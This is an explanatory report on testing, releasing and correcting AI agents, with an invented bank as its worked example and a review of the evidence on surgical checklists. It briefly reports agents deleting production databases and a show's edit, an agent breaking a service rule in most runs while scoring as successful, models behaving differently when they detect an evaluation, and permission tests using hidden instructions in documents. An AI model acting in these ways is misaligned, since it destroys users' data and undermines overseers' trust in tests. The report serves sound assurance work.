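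Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning mode that cannot change live code. Its chief executive also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV (2025). Replit's documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the production database. But if the agent deletes a table from the development database, publishing the application deletes it from production too, so the user has to check for such changes before publishing.

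In both cases, the first answer about whether the data could be recovered was wrong. A team can check whether recovery works before an emergency by deleting a dummy database through every route the agent's credentials allow and timing the restore. Some losses may be permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a show's finished season and months of work.

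### Appeals by affected people

People affected by an agent's output may notice errors the organisation missed, because they know their own history. To use that knowledge, they need four things.

People affected by a decision need notice that an agent contributed to it, with instructions and a deadline for challenging it. They also need reasons specific enough to answer. A client would struggle to answer "We could not establish your source of wealth", but could disprove "A registry lists you as the owner of a shipping company that you did not declare" if it were wrong.

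The reviewer should start from the original documents and the new evidence from the person appealing, and reach a conclusion before seeing the memo or the first officer's reasons. Otherwise the appeal may only confirm that the officer followed the memo. The person also needs a way to correct the facts, both in the organisation's records and at the source, or the next search may return the same error.

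If ten refused clients appeal each month and a proper review takes three hours, appeals will take 30 hours of staff time a month. In a month when the agent stops early on 100 of the riskiest files, the bank's four officers together have only about 22 hours left after their other reviews. The bank therefore needs another reviewer, who would also be more independent than the officers.

EU law gives people some of these protections, but each right covers a different group:

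| Provision | Who can use it | What it gives them | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | People subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, when the organisation relies on a contract or explicit consent | Human intervention, a chance to give their point of view and a way to contest the decision | Does not apply when a person genuinely makes the decision |
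| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People subject to a deployer's decision based on a high-risk system in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Gives no right to a new decision, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the explanation |
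| GDPR, Articles 16 and 19 | Anyone about whom the organisation holds inaccurate personal data | Correction of the data, and notice of it to those who received the data unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Does not reopen a decision |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, from July 2027 | Customers about whom a bank makes decisions using automated or AI systems | An explanation and a way to challenge the decision | Does not cover suspicion reports |

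After the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 can also cover a score on which another company's decision strongly depends. If a law authorises a decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

The invented bank's agent is not in the high-risk class, so Article 86 does not apply to it. Article 22(3) may not apply either if officers make their own decisions. The right to correction does apply, and it is the only one in the table that also helps relatives, business partners and namesakes. Few of them will use it, though, because most do not know the memo exists.

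### Changes that reopen the checklist

A correction often requires a new prompt or tool, which can introduce new errors. A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. Cuneo and colleagues recommend matching the evaluation to the change instead of running the same tests for every change. A new model also needs to be tested against the authority limits and escalation rules in Arora and colleagues' delegation policy, because a more accurate model may be more likely to attempt actions it is not allowed to take.

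| Change | Example at the invented bank | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier retires the pinned version | Everything, including prohibited actions, stop conditions and treatment of missing evidence |
| Prompt | Compliance rewords the rule on independent sources | The reference files, new files that test the reworded rule, and attempts at each prohibited action |
| Tool | The registry changes its search system | Failed searches, timeouts, repeated requests and permissions |
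| Data | The bank adds another country's registry | Matching of names, dates and conflicting sources in files from that country |
| Scale | The number of files rises from 1,000 to 1,500 a month | Officers' workload and catch rate, query limits, and the time needed to stop the agent and trace an error |
| Authority | The agent may email clients to ask for documents | Emails to the wrong person, hidden instructions in replies, and the plans for stopping and compensation |

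Teams can miss a change in scale because the software stays the same. If 30% of the 1,500 files still needed a 40-minute review and the rest needed 15 minutes, the officers would need about 563 hours a month, but they have 480.

Small changes can also add up. If five prompt changes each raised the rate of material errors by 0.2 percentage points, the team might consider each increase too small to matter, although together they would add a full point. The team should therefore compare each new version with both the originally approved version and the previous one.

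Returning to an earlier version is often the fastest way to stop a new error, but it does not fix the memos the faulty version wrote, which still have to go through the other steps.

### A registry entry that belonged to someone else

Suppose the invented bank refuses a client because a registry lists him as the owner of a shipping company he did not declare. The registry shows only the owner's month and year of birth, and both match his. On appeal, he produces a certified copy of the original filing, which gives the owner's full date of birth and proves the company belongs to a namesake.

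The bank should not delete the registry entry, which is correct but was linked to this client by mistake. An officer adds the filing to the client's file, where the agent will find it next time.

The compliance data manager then searches the log for the entry's identifier and finds it in nine files. In six of them, the agent had rejected the entry as irrelevant. The other three need different corrections:

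- The client's own refusal goes to the appeals reviewer for a new decision.
- The file of his business partner is still open. Its memo mentions an undeclared link to the shipping company, so the bank withdraws the memo and the agent writes a new one.
- The bank had accepted his sister, whose wealth came from a gift from him. The shipping company was the only independent evidence that he could afford the gift, so that claim is now "not established", and an officer has to ask for other evidence.

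The bank can't limit the search to people who might complain. The sister, for example, had no reason to object to the error in her file because it was in her favour.

Next, the bank looks for the same mistake with other entries. It finds 140 files in which the agent identified someone only by name and month and year of birth. At 15 minutes each, checking them takes 35 hours, so the bank accepts fewer new files that month. It starts with the refused clients, because they may be suffering harm without knowing why.

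The error may also have spread beyond the files. If the client's old memo was one of the bank's reference files, the test has been marking correct answers as wrong, and its expected result needs to be changed. If the bank sent a suspicion report based on the entry, it should send a correction to the authority that received it, but it may be unable to tell the client that the report exists. Accepting the client now will not recover the fees he paid an adviser to prove his identity, so the bank offers to reimburse them.

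### The invented bank's entries

All the owners, time limits and other figures are invented. The time for each step runs from the end of the previous one.

| Step | Owner | Time limit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Head of compliance | One working day to assess a reported error | A test complaint each quarter must reach the owner the same day |
| Stop | Any compliance officer, without further approval | 15 minutes | An officer stops the agent in the middle of a test file each month |
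| Contain | Compliance data manager | One hour to lock memos that may have the same error | An officer tries to open a locked test memo |
| Find | Compliance data manager | Two working days | Internal audit picks a registry entry, and the manager must list every file that used it |
| Correct | An officer who did not make the first decision | Five working days for refusals, ten for other files | After someone withdraws an entry in a copy of the system, every claim that depended on it must lose its label |
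| Compensate | General counsel | An offer within 30 days | Staff work through one invented claim a year |
| Change | Head of compliance | 20 working days | The error becomes a reference file, which the agent must handle correctly |

| Checklist line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reversing changes | The draft folder keeps every version of a memo, and the agent cannot delete any. |
| Report purchases | The ordering software gives each approved purchase one idempotency key. After a timeout, it queries the original order. If the result is still unclear, an officer contacts the supplier. |
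| Identity matching | A name with only a month and year of birth is no longer enough. Without another matching detail, the agent marks the identity as unresolved. |
| Notice and reasons | Every refusal letter states that an AI agent prepared material for the decision, gives the specific reasons and explains how to appeal, within the limits of the law on suspicion reports. |
| Appeals | Clients have 60 days to appeal. A reviewer from outside the four-officer team decides within 15 working days and reads the memo only after writing a conclusion. |
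| Correcting facts | Anyone named in a file can ask the data protection officer for a correction, whether or not they are a client. |
| Changes | Any change in the table above reopens the affected checklist lines. A change of authority reopens all of them. Compliance compares every new version with the one it first approved. |

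## Testing the agent and deciding whether to release it

Most items on a deployment checklist are predictions about how an agent will behave, and the team has to test them before anyone relies on the agent. For each test, Cuneo and colleagues propose recording the claim, the method, the pass mark, the population of cases, the workload, the version of the system and how the team will treat uncertainty. The team needs to record the population so that it doesn't test the agent on easy files and release it on hard ones, and the version so that it can show that the agent it tested is the one it is releasing.

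### From specification lines to tests

Arora and colleagues want teams to derive these tests from the delegation policy instead of improvising them after the agent is built. For their hospital agent, that means testing whether it oversteps its authority, leaves out sources or fails to escalate. IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes the task, follows procedures and approval rules, calls tools correctly, and copes with errors and unusual cases. Some of the tests for the invented bank might look like this, with invented figures. Every test uses model 4, prompt 12 and policy 7.

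| Claim | Method | Pass mark | Test population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task: no more than 3% of memos have a material error | Graders compare each memo with the documents and registries | 95% upper bound of 3% or less for each group | 300 simple and 300 complex closed files |
| Tool choice: the agent runs every required search | Software compares the query log with an officer's list | Complete in 98% of files | The same 600 files |
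| Permissions: the agent cannot open another client's file or contact anyone outside compliance | Testers ask it to, openly and through hidden text in documents | Every attempt fails | 200 attempts, covering every prohibited action |
| Escalation: the agent stops when two people match the client equally well | Testers build files that meet the condition and files that almost do | Stops in 49 of 50 and continues in 45 of 50 | 100 constructed files |
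| Failed tools: a failed search never becomes "no match" | Testers disconnect registries at random moments | No exceptions | 100 files |
| Repeated runs: the same file produces the same labels | Ten runs of each file | No claim changes between "supported" and "contradicted" | 60 reference files |

The escalation test needs the near misses because, without them, an agent that stopped on every file would pass. When testing tool choice, IMDA would also check the inputs, permissions and order of the calls. If the bank's agent searched by name before reading the registration number, it could use the right registry and still find the wrong company.

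A permission test should include indirect requests. In one of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited, using seven user accounts and four business areas. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about data those accounts were not allowed to see, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. They compared the answers with those given to an authorised account, because a leaked figure is hard to recognise without knowing the real one.

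Repeated runs reveal only unstable mistakes. An agent that always gets the same files wrong will pass this test.

### Testing the whole system

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, analysed 456 recorded runs in which an agent served simulated telephone customers. The benchmark scored only the outcome of each run. One rule forbade the agent to restore a line after seeing that the contract had ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, and the benchmark counted 22 of those 30 as successes.

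Checking each rule catches these violations, but it can miss bad decisions that follow the rules. In another run, the agent checked a customer's data use, as the rules required before it sold more. It found that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told them they had plenty left, and then sold them a top-up. The bank's tests could miss a similar failure if they checked whether the agent searched the insolvency register but not whether the memo reflected the result. The model in these runs dates from early 2025, so current agents may break fewer rules, but scoring only the outcome would still hide any violations.

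A software check rejected all 30 forbidden requests when Huang replayed them through it. This control therefore makes the model much safer, which is one reason to test the assembled system rather than the model alone. The test should also use the real connections between components, because a control that works in isolation can fail when the agent reaches a tool by another route.

An agent's performance in use also depends on the people who review its work. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems audit 750 medical cases and assumed that clinicians would review the cases in which a system reported low confidence. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% accuracy, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a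 better guide to its mistakes. No clinicians took part, and the result depends on the researchers' assumption that reviewers would be right 90% of the time.

The bank should grade the memos that reach officers after all the automatic checks. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) points out that estimating a release rule's error rate requires evaluating the answers that the rule would release. Grading first drafts instead would count errors that the checks remove and miss any that the repairs introduce.

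### Errors that an average hides

Suppose the agent makes material errors in 20 of 1,000 files, or 2%, which is within the bank's limit. If 100 of the files involve family trusts and 15 of the errors are in those files, the error rate is 15% for trust files and about 0.6% for the rest. Reporting results by type of file and group of clients would reveal the difference.

An average also gives a misspelled street name the same weight as the wrong person. Cuneo and colleagues prevent this by requiring an agent to pass every critical case, including those for a wrong payee and a false report that a task is complete. A list of critical cases covers only errors the team has thought of, so graders should also be able to mark an unexpected error as critical.

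### A fictional banking assistant

The main example from Cuneo and colleagues shows where such tests come from. A fictional banking group with one bank in the US and one in the EU wants an assistant that explains accounts, reviews bills and arranges payments that clients approve. The group starts with its obligations, works out what could cause it to break them, and then specifies a test, a control and the evidence to keep. Four of these chains, simplified, are:

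| Obligation | Risk | Test before release | Control in use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group's own service charter: correct results without higher total cost | Invented balances or misread bills | Experts compare the results with the existing service | Checks that answers match bank data; access to a person | Sources, answers, corrections and costs |
| US rules on protecting customer information | Hidden instructions in a bill redirect the agent | Attacks on the model and the assembled agent; scans of its tools | Only approved tools and versions; inspection of what they return | Findings and how the bank resolved them |
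| EU data protection law | One client sees another's data | Attempts to cross accounts and sessions | Access checks wherever data is stored | Each permission granted or denied |
| US and EU payment rules | A payment goes to the wrong payee or goes out twice | Changed payees, withdrawn approvals and timeouts | Approval tied to one exact payment; protection against duplicates | The approval and the payment system's result |

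A team can also use the chains to find obligations that haven't been verified because they have no test, and tests that may be a waste of money because they aren't tied to any obligation, risk or objective.

The group then checks which of the capabilities it already has, using four states of readiness:

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Evidence shows that it is adequate for a stated scope, version and workload | The payment service, for existing banking |
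| Partially sufficient | Some of the required properties are proven, with known limitations | Central logging, which does not yet connect the agent's steps to payments |
| Absent | Nothing provides it | Tests of the assistant and guardrails around it |
| Not yet demonstrated | A candidate exists, but nobody has evaluated it | The assistant's connection to the payment service |

The payment service is sufficient for the work it already does, but this does not show that an agent can use it safely. Distinguishing "absent" from "not yet demonstrated" helps with planning because an absent capability has to be built, while an undemonstrated one has to be tested. If the bank buys evaluation software, it still has to show that the software can evaluate this assistant and that the assistant passed.

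The verdict allows engineering and evaluation to proceed but does not yet authorise deployment. Before releasing the assistant, the group must meet three separate conditions. It must close the technical gaps, establish that the law and its own policies permit the release in each bank, and have an accountable person accept the remaining risk.

This case is easy because nobody has tested the assistant yet and most of the controls do not exist. The decision is harder when an agent passes nearly every check, and the team then needs to know how much its test results can prove.

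### What 300 clean files can show

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in a proportion *p* of files. If the files are independent, the probability of finding no serious error in *n* files is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the bank's 1,000 files a month, it gives:

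| Files tested, with no serious error | 95% upper bound | Files a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

An agent with a perfect result on 300 files could therefore still make ten serious errors a month. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses the same rule and plans a few hundred runs per condition to show that damage occurs in less than 1% of them. Accepting less confidence reduces the number of runs needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 clean runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, whereas 95% confidence takes 59.

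The upper bound rises with each error graders find. With 300 files, it is 1.6% for one error, 2.1% for two, 2.6% for three and slightly more than 3% for four. The bank's limit for material errors is 3%, so the agent can make at most three in each group of 300. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would pass this test only about 15% of the time, and the bank would need to grade far more files to recognise reliably that such an agent meets the limit. Chatrath and colleagues apply the same principle to success rates, requiring the lower confidence bound, not just the average, to reach the target.

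Buyers should apply this reasoning to suppliers' claims. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported failure rate of 0% without a denominator or rounding convention does not establish that there were no failures. If the supplier ran 20 trials and saw no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%.

### What breaks the calculation

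*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates of this kind depend on assumptions that the audits do not test. One of these assumptions is that the test files resemble future files. The bank's closed files leave out clients who gave up halfway, perhaps because their documents were hard to obtain, and they include nothing from a registry the bank added last week. The bank should draw the test files at random from recent cases, including abandoned ones.

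Files the developers used to improve the agent are also unrepresentative, because the agent is already adjusted to them. Chatrath and colleagues used 375 cases to choose each system's review policy, froze the policy, and tested it on another 375. If a team changes anything after seeing the results on the second set, it needs new cases to test the changed version.

The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. Huang's 456 runs covered 114 tasks, with four attempts at each. The agent never broke the rule allowing at most one tool call per message. Treating all the runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.66% for violations of that rule, but counting each task once gives 2.6%. The bank would have the same problem if its 300 files came from 60 families whose members shared documents and advisers. In the worst case, it would have only 60 independent cases and an upper bound of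 4.9%.

A larger sample doesn't help if the agent behaves differently when someone tests it. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well models recognise evaluations, a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. How much this matters in practice is unclear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The bank can remove obvious clues, such as a client named "Test Person", but observing the agent on real work is a better remedy.

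### Releasing the agent in stages

Staged release provides that evidence while limiting the harm. In the first stage, the agent runs alongside the old process. It writes memos on live files, but the people deciding on those clients don't see them. Graders compare its memos with the ones people wrote. They also check a random sample in full, because comparison would miss any mistake that the agent and the person both made.

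The bank cannot learn from silent running how officers will use the memos or whether relationship managers will change which documents they upload. To find out, it needs a second stage with a small number of live files. A lack of serious errors early on is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. If 1% of memos contain a serious error, there is about a 60% chance that the first 50 contain none. The bank should therefore move to the next stage after a set number of graded files rather than a set number of weeks.

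IMDA also suggests limiting who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. In October 2025, Singapore's Government Technology Agency gave two coding assistants only to its own developers, whom it could train, and only for low-risk systems. A second phase extends access to developers in other agencies and then to outside contractors. The first phase revealed network problems and too many approval requests, which the agency dealt with before the wider release. AWS recommends releasing changes to prompts, tools and models in stages too, so that a faulty update does not reach every user at once.

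The bank should write down the conditions for stopping, like the success threshold, before each stage begins. Some events should stop the agent immediately, such as a successful prohibited action or one client's data appearing in another client's memo. For less serious errors, the bank needs to set a numerical limit. If the bank stops the agent when four of 50 memos have material errors, an agent with an error rate of exactly 3% would trigger a false alarm about 6% of the time, and an agent with an error rate of 10% would be stopped about 75% of the time.

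### Who signs

PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, uses a system of three agents to draft sections of internal reports. According to IMDA, it divides responsibility among four parties:

- The use case owner confirms that the system meets a real business need and suits its purpose, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for human oversight.
- The technology risk management team helps assess security, compliance and other risks, and advises on controls.
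- The AI Factory, PwC's development team, builds and maintains the system and its guardrails, and monitors changes to the model.
- The people who use a draft check it for accuracy and completeness, and approve it before anyone relies on it.

This arrangement prevents the development team from leaving users to deal with a change in the model. But the risk team in the case study has an advisory role, and the case study does not specify who can refuse a release. An organisation that copied this arrangement would need to give someone that power. The World Economic Forum requires approval from both the deployment owner, who is accountable for the agent's results, and a separate risk owner.

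The sponsor, who proposed the project and may have promised savings from it, should not be the only one deciding whether to release the agent. The decision often depends on close calls. If graders find four errors in the bank's 300 simple files, the agent fails, but it passes if someone reclassifies one of those errors as immaterial. A sponsor could do that in good faith. The graders should therefore classify every error before anyone adds up the results, and they should not report to the sponsor.

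Giving the decision only to the risk owner has the opposite problem. The risk owner may take the blame for a bad release but gets little credit for a good one, so refusing is safer for them, even when the existing process makes more errors than the agent. Requiring both signatures makes each side answer the other's argument. The World Economic Forum also advises deciding in advance how to resolve disagreements between the people responsible for operations and risk.

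### The invented bank's entries

In this invented example, graders found two material errors in the 300 simple files and seven in the 300 complex ones. The upper bound on the error rate for simple files is 2.1%, so the agent passes on those. For complex files, the measured rate is 2.3% but the upper bound is about 4.3%, so the bank has not shown that the agent meets its 3% limit. Five of the seven errors involved family trusts. The bank releases the agent for simple files only and sends complex ones through its existing process.

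| Checklist line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Model 4, prompt 12, policy 7. The authorisation covers no other version. |
| Graders | Three former compliance officers on contract, who report to internal audit. Grading 600 memos at 40 minutes each takes them 400 hours. |
| Simple files | Sufficient. |
| Complex files | Partially sufficient. The developers will correct the handling of trusts, and the graders will test the new version on 300 complex files that nobody has used before. |
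| Permissions and failed tools | Sufficient. None of the 200 prohibited attempts succeeded, and no failed search became "no match". |
| Officers' time | Not yet demonstrated, because no officer has used the memos for a live decision. The small-volume stage will measure it against the limit of 30 minutes. |
| Stage 1: silent | One month on all files. Graders check every material disagreement with the existing process, plus 100 random simple files. The agent moves on if those 100 contain no more than three material errors. |
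| Stage 2: small volume | 50 simple files a month for four months. Graders check every memo before the officer decides. |
| Stage 3: wider | All simple files, if stage 2 produced no more than three material errors in total and met the time limit. Graders check 50 random memos a month. |
| Immediate stop | Any prohibited action that succeeds, another client's data in a memo, or a refusal based on a material error. |
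| Stop and investigate | Four or more material errors in any 50 graded memos. |
| Signatures | The head of compliance, as deployment owner, and the chief risk officer, who can refuse. The chief operating officer, who sponsors the project, presents the case but does not sign. The board's risk committee settles disagreements. |
| Decision | Stage 1 may begin. Each later stage needs both signatures again, and the authorisation expires after 12 months. |

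## Whether checklists improve outcomes

The invented bank has now filled in its checklist, but that is not evidence that the checklist made the agent safer. The best evidence on whether checklists change results comes from surgery, because researchers there can count deaths and complications.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are about the patient, such as whether they have had antibiotics within the past hour, and others require team members to introduce themselves and discuss what could go wrong.

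*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced at eight hospitals in eight countries with 3,955 treated afterwards. Hospitals around the world soon adopted the checklist, and in 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland et al., 2015) reported a randomised trial in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist one after another, in random order.

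| Study | Deaths before and after | Complications before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues: eight hospitals | 1.5% and 0.8% | 11.0% and 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues: Ontario | 0.71% and 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% and 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues: Norway, procedures where teams used the whole checklist | 1.6% and 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% and 11.5% |

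The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher, which is consistent with a worthwhile benefit but not with anything like the halving in the first study. The first study also found a smaller drop in rich countries, where deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that chance could explain.

### Why the results differ

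One explanation is that the early studies overestimated the benefit. In a before-and-after comparison, the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime can be mistaken for effects of the checklist, and people may work more carefully when they know that researchers are watching. Before the checklist was introduced, one hospital in the first study already performed all six tracked safety steps for 94.1% of patients. Afterwards the figure was 94.2%, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Either the checklist helped in a way that those steps don't measure, such as by improving communication, or something else caused the improvement.

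Urbach and colleagues added, in a reply to their critics titled *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), that teams tend to use the checklist for low-risk patients and skip it in emergencies. Studies that count only completed checklists therefore make the checklist look more effective than it is. Selective publication can have the same effect. After adoption, complications fell significantly at six Ontario hospitals and rose significantly at three, so if only the six had published their results, readers would have thought the checklist worked.

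Study design can't explain the whole difference, because the Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison. The Norwegian trial had a stronger design and also found a large fall in complications. The trial's 11.5% figure excludes procedures where teams skipped part of the checklist, but complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points when Haugen and colleagues counted every procedure. However, the trial had only five groups, and the researchers had to adjust for large changes in the mix of operations during the trial.

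Another explanation is that Ontario's hospitals did not really use the checklist, although they reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist covered an editorial on the study by Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Recent video evidence makes this explanation more plausible. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) studied 212 procedures at one centre. Teams reported completing an average of 95.5% of the items in the check before the incision, but the recordings showed 46.8%. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the check at all. One centre can't establish what happened in Ontario more than a decade earlier, but the gap shows that reported completion can far exceed actual completion.

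Teamwork may matter more than the checklist items. The hospitals in the first study received data on their own weaknesses, trained their staff and introduced team briefings. Ontario did not require team training, although 97 of its 101 hospitals ran some special programme or course. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a review of 300 studies, found clearer benefits for communication, understanding of the case and safety culture than for complications and deaths. Only 38% of the studies described how teams completed the checklist, so in most of this research it is unclear whether teams discussed the items carefully or just read them out quickly.

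Leape also argued, in an interview with Newsday, that hospitals build teamwork by adapting the checklist. The hospitals in the first study adapted it, while 79 of the 92 Ontario hospitals that shared their checklists used the same national version. The Ontario results varied little by type of checklist, but only nine hospitals had customised theirs, so this was a weak test of the idea.

Results from South Carolina fit both of these explanations. Mathias (2017) reports that deaths after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, and rose from 3.5% to 3.71% in the state's other 44. But hospitals that volunteered for a long programme and finished it may have been improving anyway.

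Later reviews favour the checklist but do not settle whether it improves outcomes. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) assessed three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. All three found fewer complications, and either deaths or the odds of death were about a quarter lower. However, the underlying studies were mostly observational, and González Mariño rated confidence in all three meta-analyses as "critically low". The checklist probably helps when teams carry out the checks, but requiring hospitals to report its use does not seem to ensure that teams do so.

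### Evidence from AI teams

Surgical checklists are an imperfect guide to deployment checklists for AI agents. A surgical team repeats the same short list for each patient, many of its steps have known benefits, and most of the results are visible within 30 days. A deployment checklist is mostly design decisions that a team makes once for each agent, and some errors may never be noticed. A bank, for example, may never learn that it refused an honest client. The surgical studies can therefore show that a checklist's effect depends on how people use it, but they can't show that a deployment checklist works.

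Research on AI checklists began with their design. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020) describes a fairness checklist that Madaio, Stark and colleagues developed with 48 practitioners. They were responding to the abstract ethical principles that many organisations had published, and to checklists that might be misused because they did not fit practitioners' needs. A follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, examines how practitioners adapt such a list, since one written for every possible use may be too general for any of them. Leape made a similar argument about hospitals. Designing a checklist with the people who will use it can make it more usable, but that does not show that it makes their systems fairer.

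More recent studies come closer to testing effects. *AI LEGO* (2025) compared tools for finding potential harms in plans for AI systems. Developers drafted the plans, and then product managers and designers looked for harms in them. Each team used more than one tool, in varying order, so the researchers could compare the tools within the same team. The study measured the harms that people identified. It does not show that a tool changes what teams release, because a team can identify a harm and still release the system unchanged.

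Participants in such studies may also be unrepresentative. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that people who already care about responsible AI are more likely to volunteer, and that earlier evaluations did not control for this. A checklist that helps these volunteers may not help a team that sees it as an obstacle. Evidence is also lacking for software that fills in part of the assessment. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) notes that nobody had tested whether the AI suggestions in tools such as Microsoft's improve impact assessments.

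The frameworks for agents have even less evidence behind them. AI-GRACE has no empirical validation, and Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that the reliability of its readiness judgments still needs independent testing. If two competent teams assessed the same logging system and one rated it "sufficient" and the other "partially sufficient", a risk officer could learn little from the rating.

Arora and colleagues offer as evidence only their two worked examples and the advice of two practitioners, who helped shape the documents and so cannot test them independently. The documents may still be useful. There are good arguments for many of the individual items, such as removing a tool the agent does not need, but the case for the whole checklist rests on reasoning, not measured results.

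### Objections to checklists

People can complete a checklist without doing the work. Atul Gawande, who co-wrote the eight-hospital study, said in a release carried by Medical Xpress (2017) that surgical checklists will not reduce deaths if teams treat them as "just ticking a box". A deployment checklist can make this harder by asking for results that someone else can verify, such as "no more than three material errors in 300 files" instead of "accuracy tested: yes". But this works only if someone checks the files. A demanding form also gives a busy team more reason to cheat, and a language model can produce a plausible entry for every line in minutes.

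Even an honestly completed checklist can create false confidence. A risk officer who would have hesitated over a vague proposal may approve a thick file with every line filled in. The best protection is to make gaps visible, as the invented bank did when it marked its officers' time "not yet demonstrated". But a team can only mark the gaps it knows about, and Cuneo and colleagues accept that missed risks can leave a deployment exposed despite a completed assessment.

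The strongest objection for a small team is the amount of work. The invented bank spent 400 hours on grading memos alone, which would take one person about ten weeks. A startup with four staff could reduce the work by giving its agent fewer powers, or by reusing its assessment of a component already tested under the same conditions. Neither saves much if the product is risky. A small company's agent can delete a customer's database just as a large company's can, so the amount of testing needed depends on the possible harm, not the number of employees. Some small teams will be unable to do that much testing, and the checklist then favours large firms or encourages small ones to understate the risk.

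The document also goes out of date as the agent changes. Expiry dates and review triggers help, and software can enforce some of the entries. Arora and colleagues think existing tools can do this for lists of permitted tools, limits on how long the agent keeps information, and approval rules. If the software reads these entries from the approved document, the rules it enforces will always match the document. The agent's purpose and the rules on where its information must come from are much harder to express in code, so people have to keep those entries current. Arora and colleagues leave for future research whether people do so after an incident.

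Finally, the people completing the checklist often want to release the agent, so they have a reason to pass it. Ontario's surgical checklist programme had a similar weakness. Each hospital reported its own compliance, and an operating-room nurse often judged whether the team had completed the checklist. Independent graders and a second signature reduce the problem but do not remove it, because the organisation still pays the graders and the team decides what to show them. Outsiders can seldom check the result, as most developers in the AI Agent Index have published no safety results for their agents. An external auditor with access to the system would be better, but would add to costs that small teams already struggle to meet.

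### A trial that could settle the question

Researchers could test deployment checklists much more rigorously than they first tested the surgical checklist. Cuneo and colleagues suggest comparing their framework with established practice on matched cases, with independent reviewers looking for missed requirements. A full trial could build on this in two stages, one with planted faults and one in real use. The numbers below are illustrative.

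In the first stage, each team receives the design of an agent with ten planted faults and has two weeks to prepare it for release. The faults might include a search tool that returns an empty list when it fails and an access token that covers a whole account. The researchers randomly assign whole teams, because teammates would share what they learned from the checklist. One group uses the checklist. The other gets the same amount of time and is told to review the design in its usual way, because otherwise the benefit of extra attention could be mistaken for the benefit of the checklist.

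The choice of faults could determine the trial's result. If every fault matched a line on the checklist, the trial would mostly show that people can find faults that a list describes. Someone who has never seen the checklist should therefore write half of the faults. Some teams should get a design with no faults, to test whether the checklist makes people add unnecessary restrictions. Organisations should enter all their eligible teams rather than ask for volunteers.

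Assessors then examine the finished agents without knowing which teams used the checklist, so the researchers must first remove the checklist paperwork and any wording copied from it. The main measure is the number of faults that remain in the version a team would release. Assessors should also count it as a success when a team refuses to release a dangerous agent. The researchers also record how teams use the checklist, because a gap like the one on the surgical videos might not be visible in self-reports.

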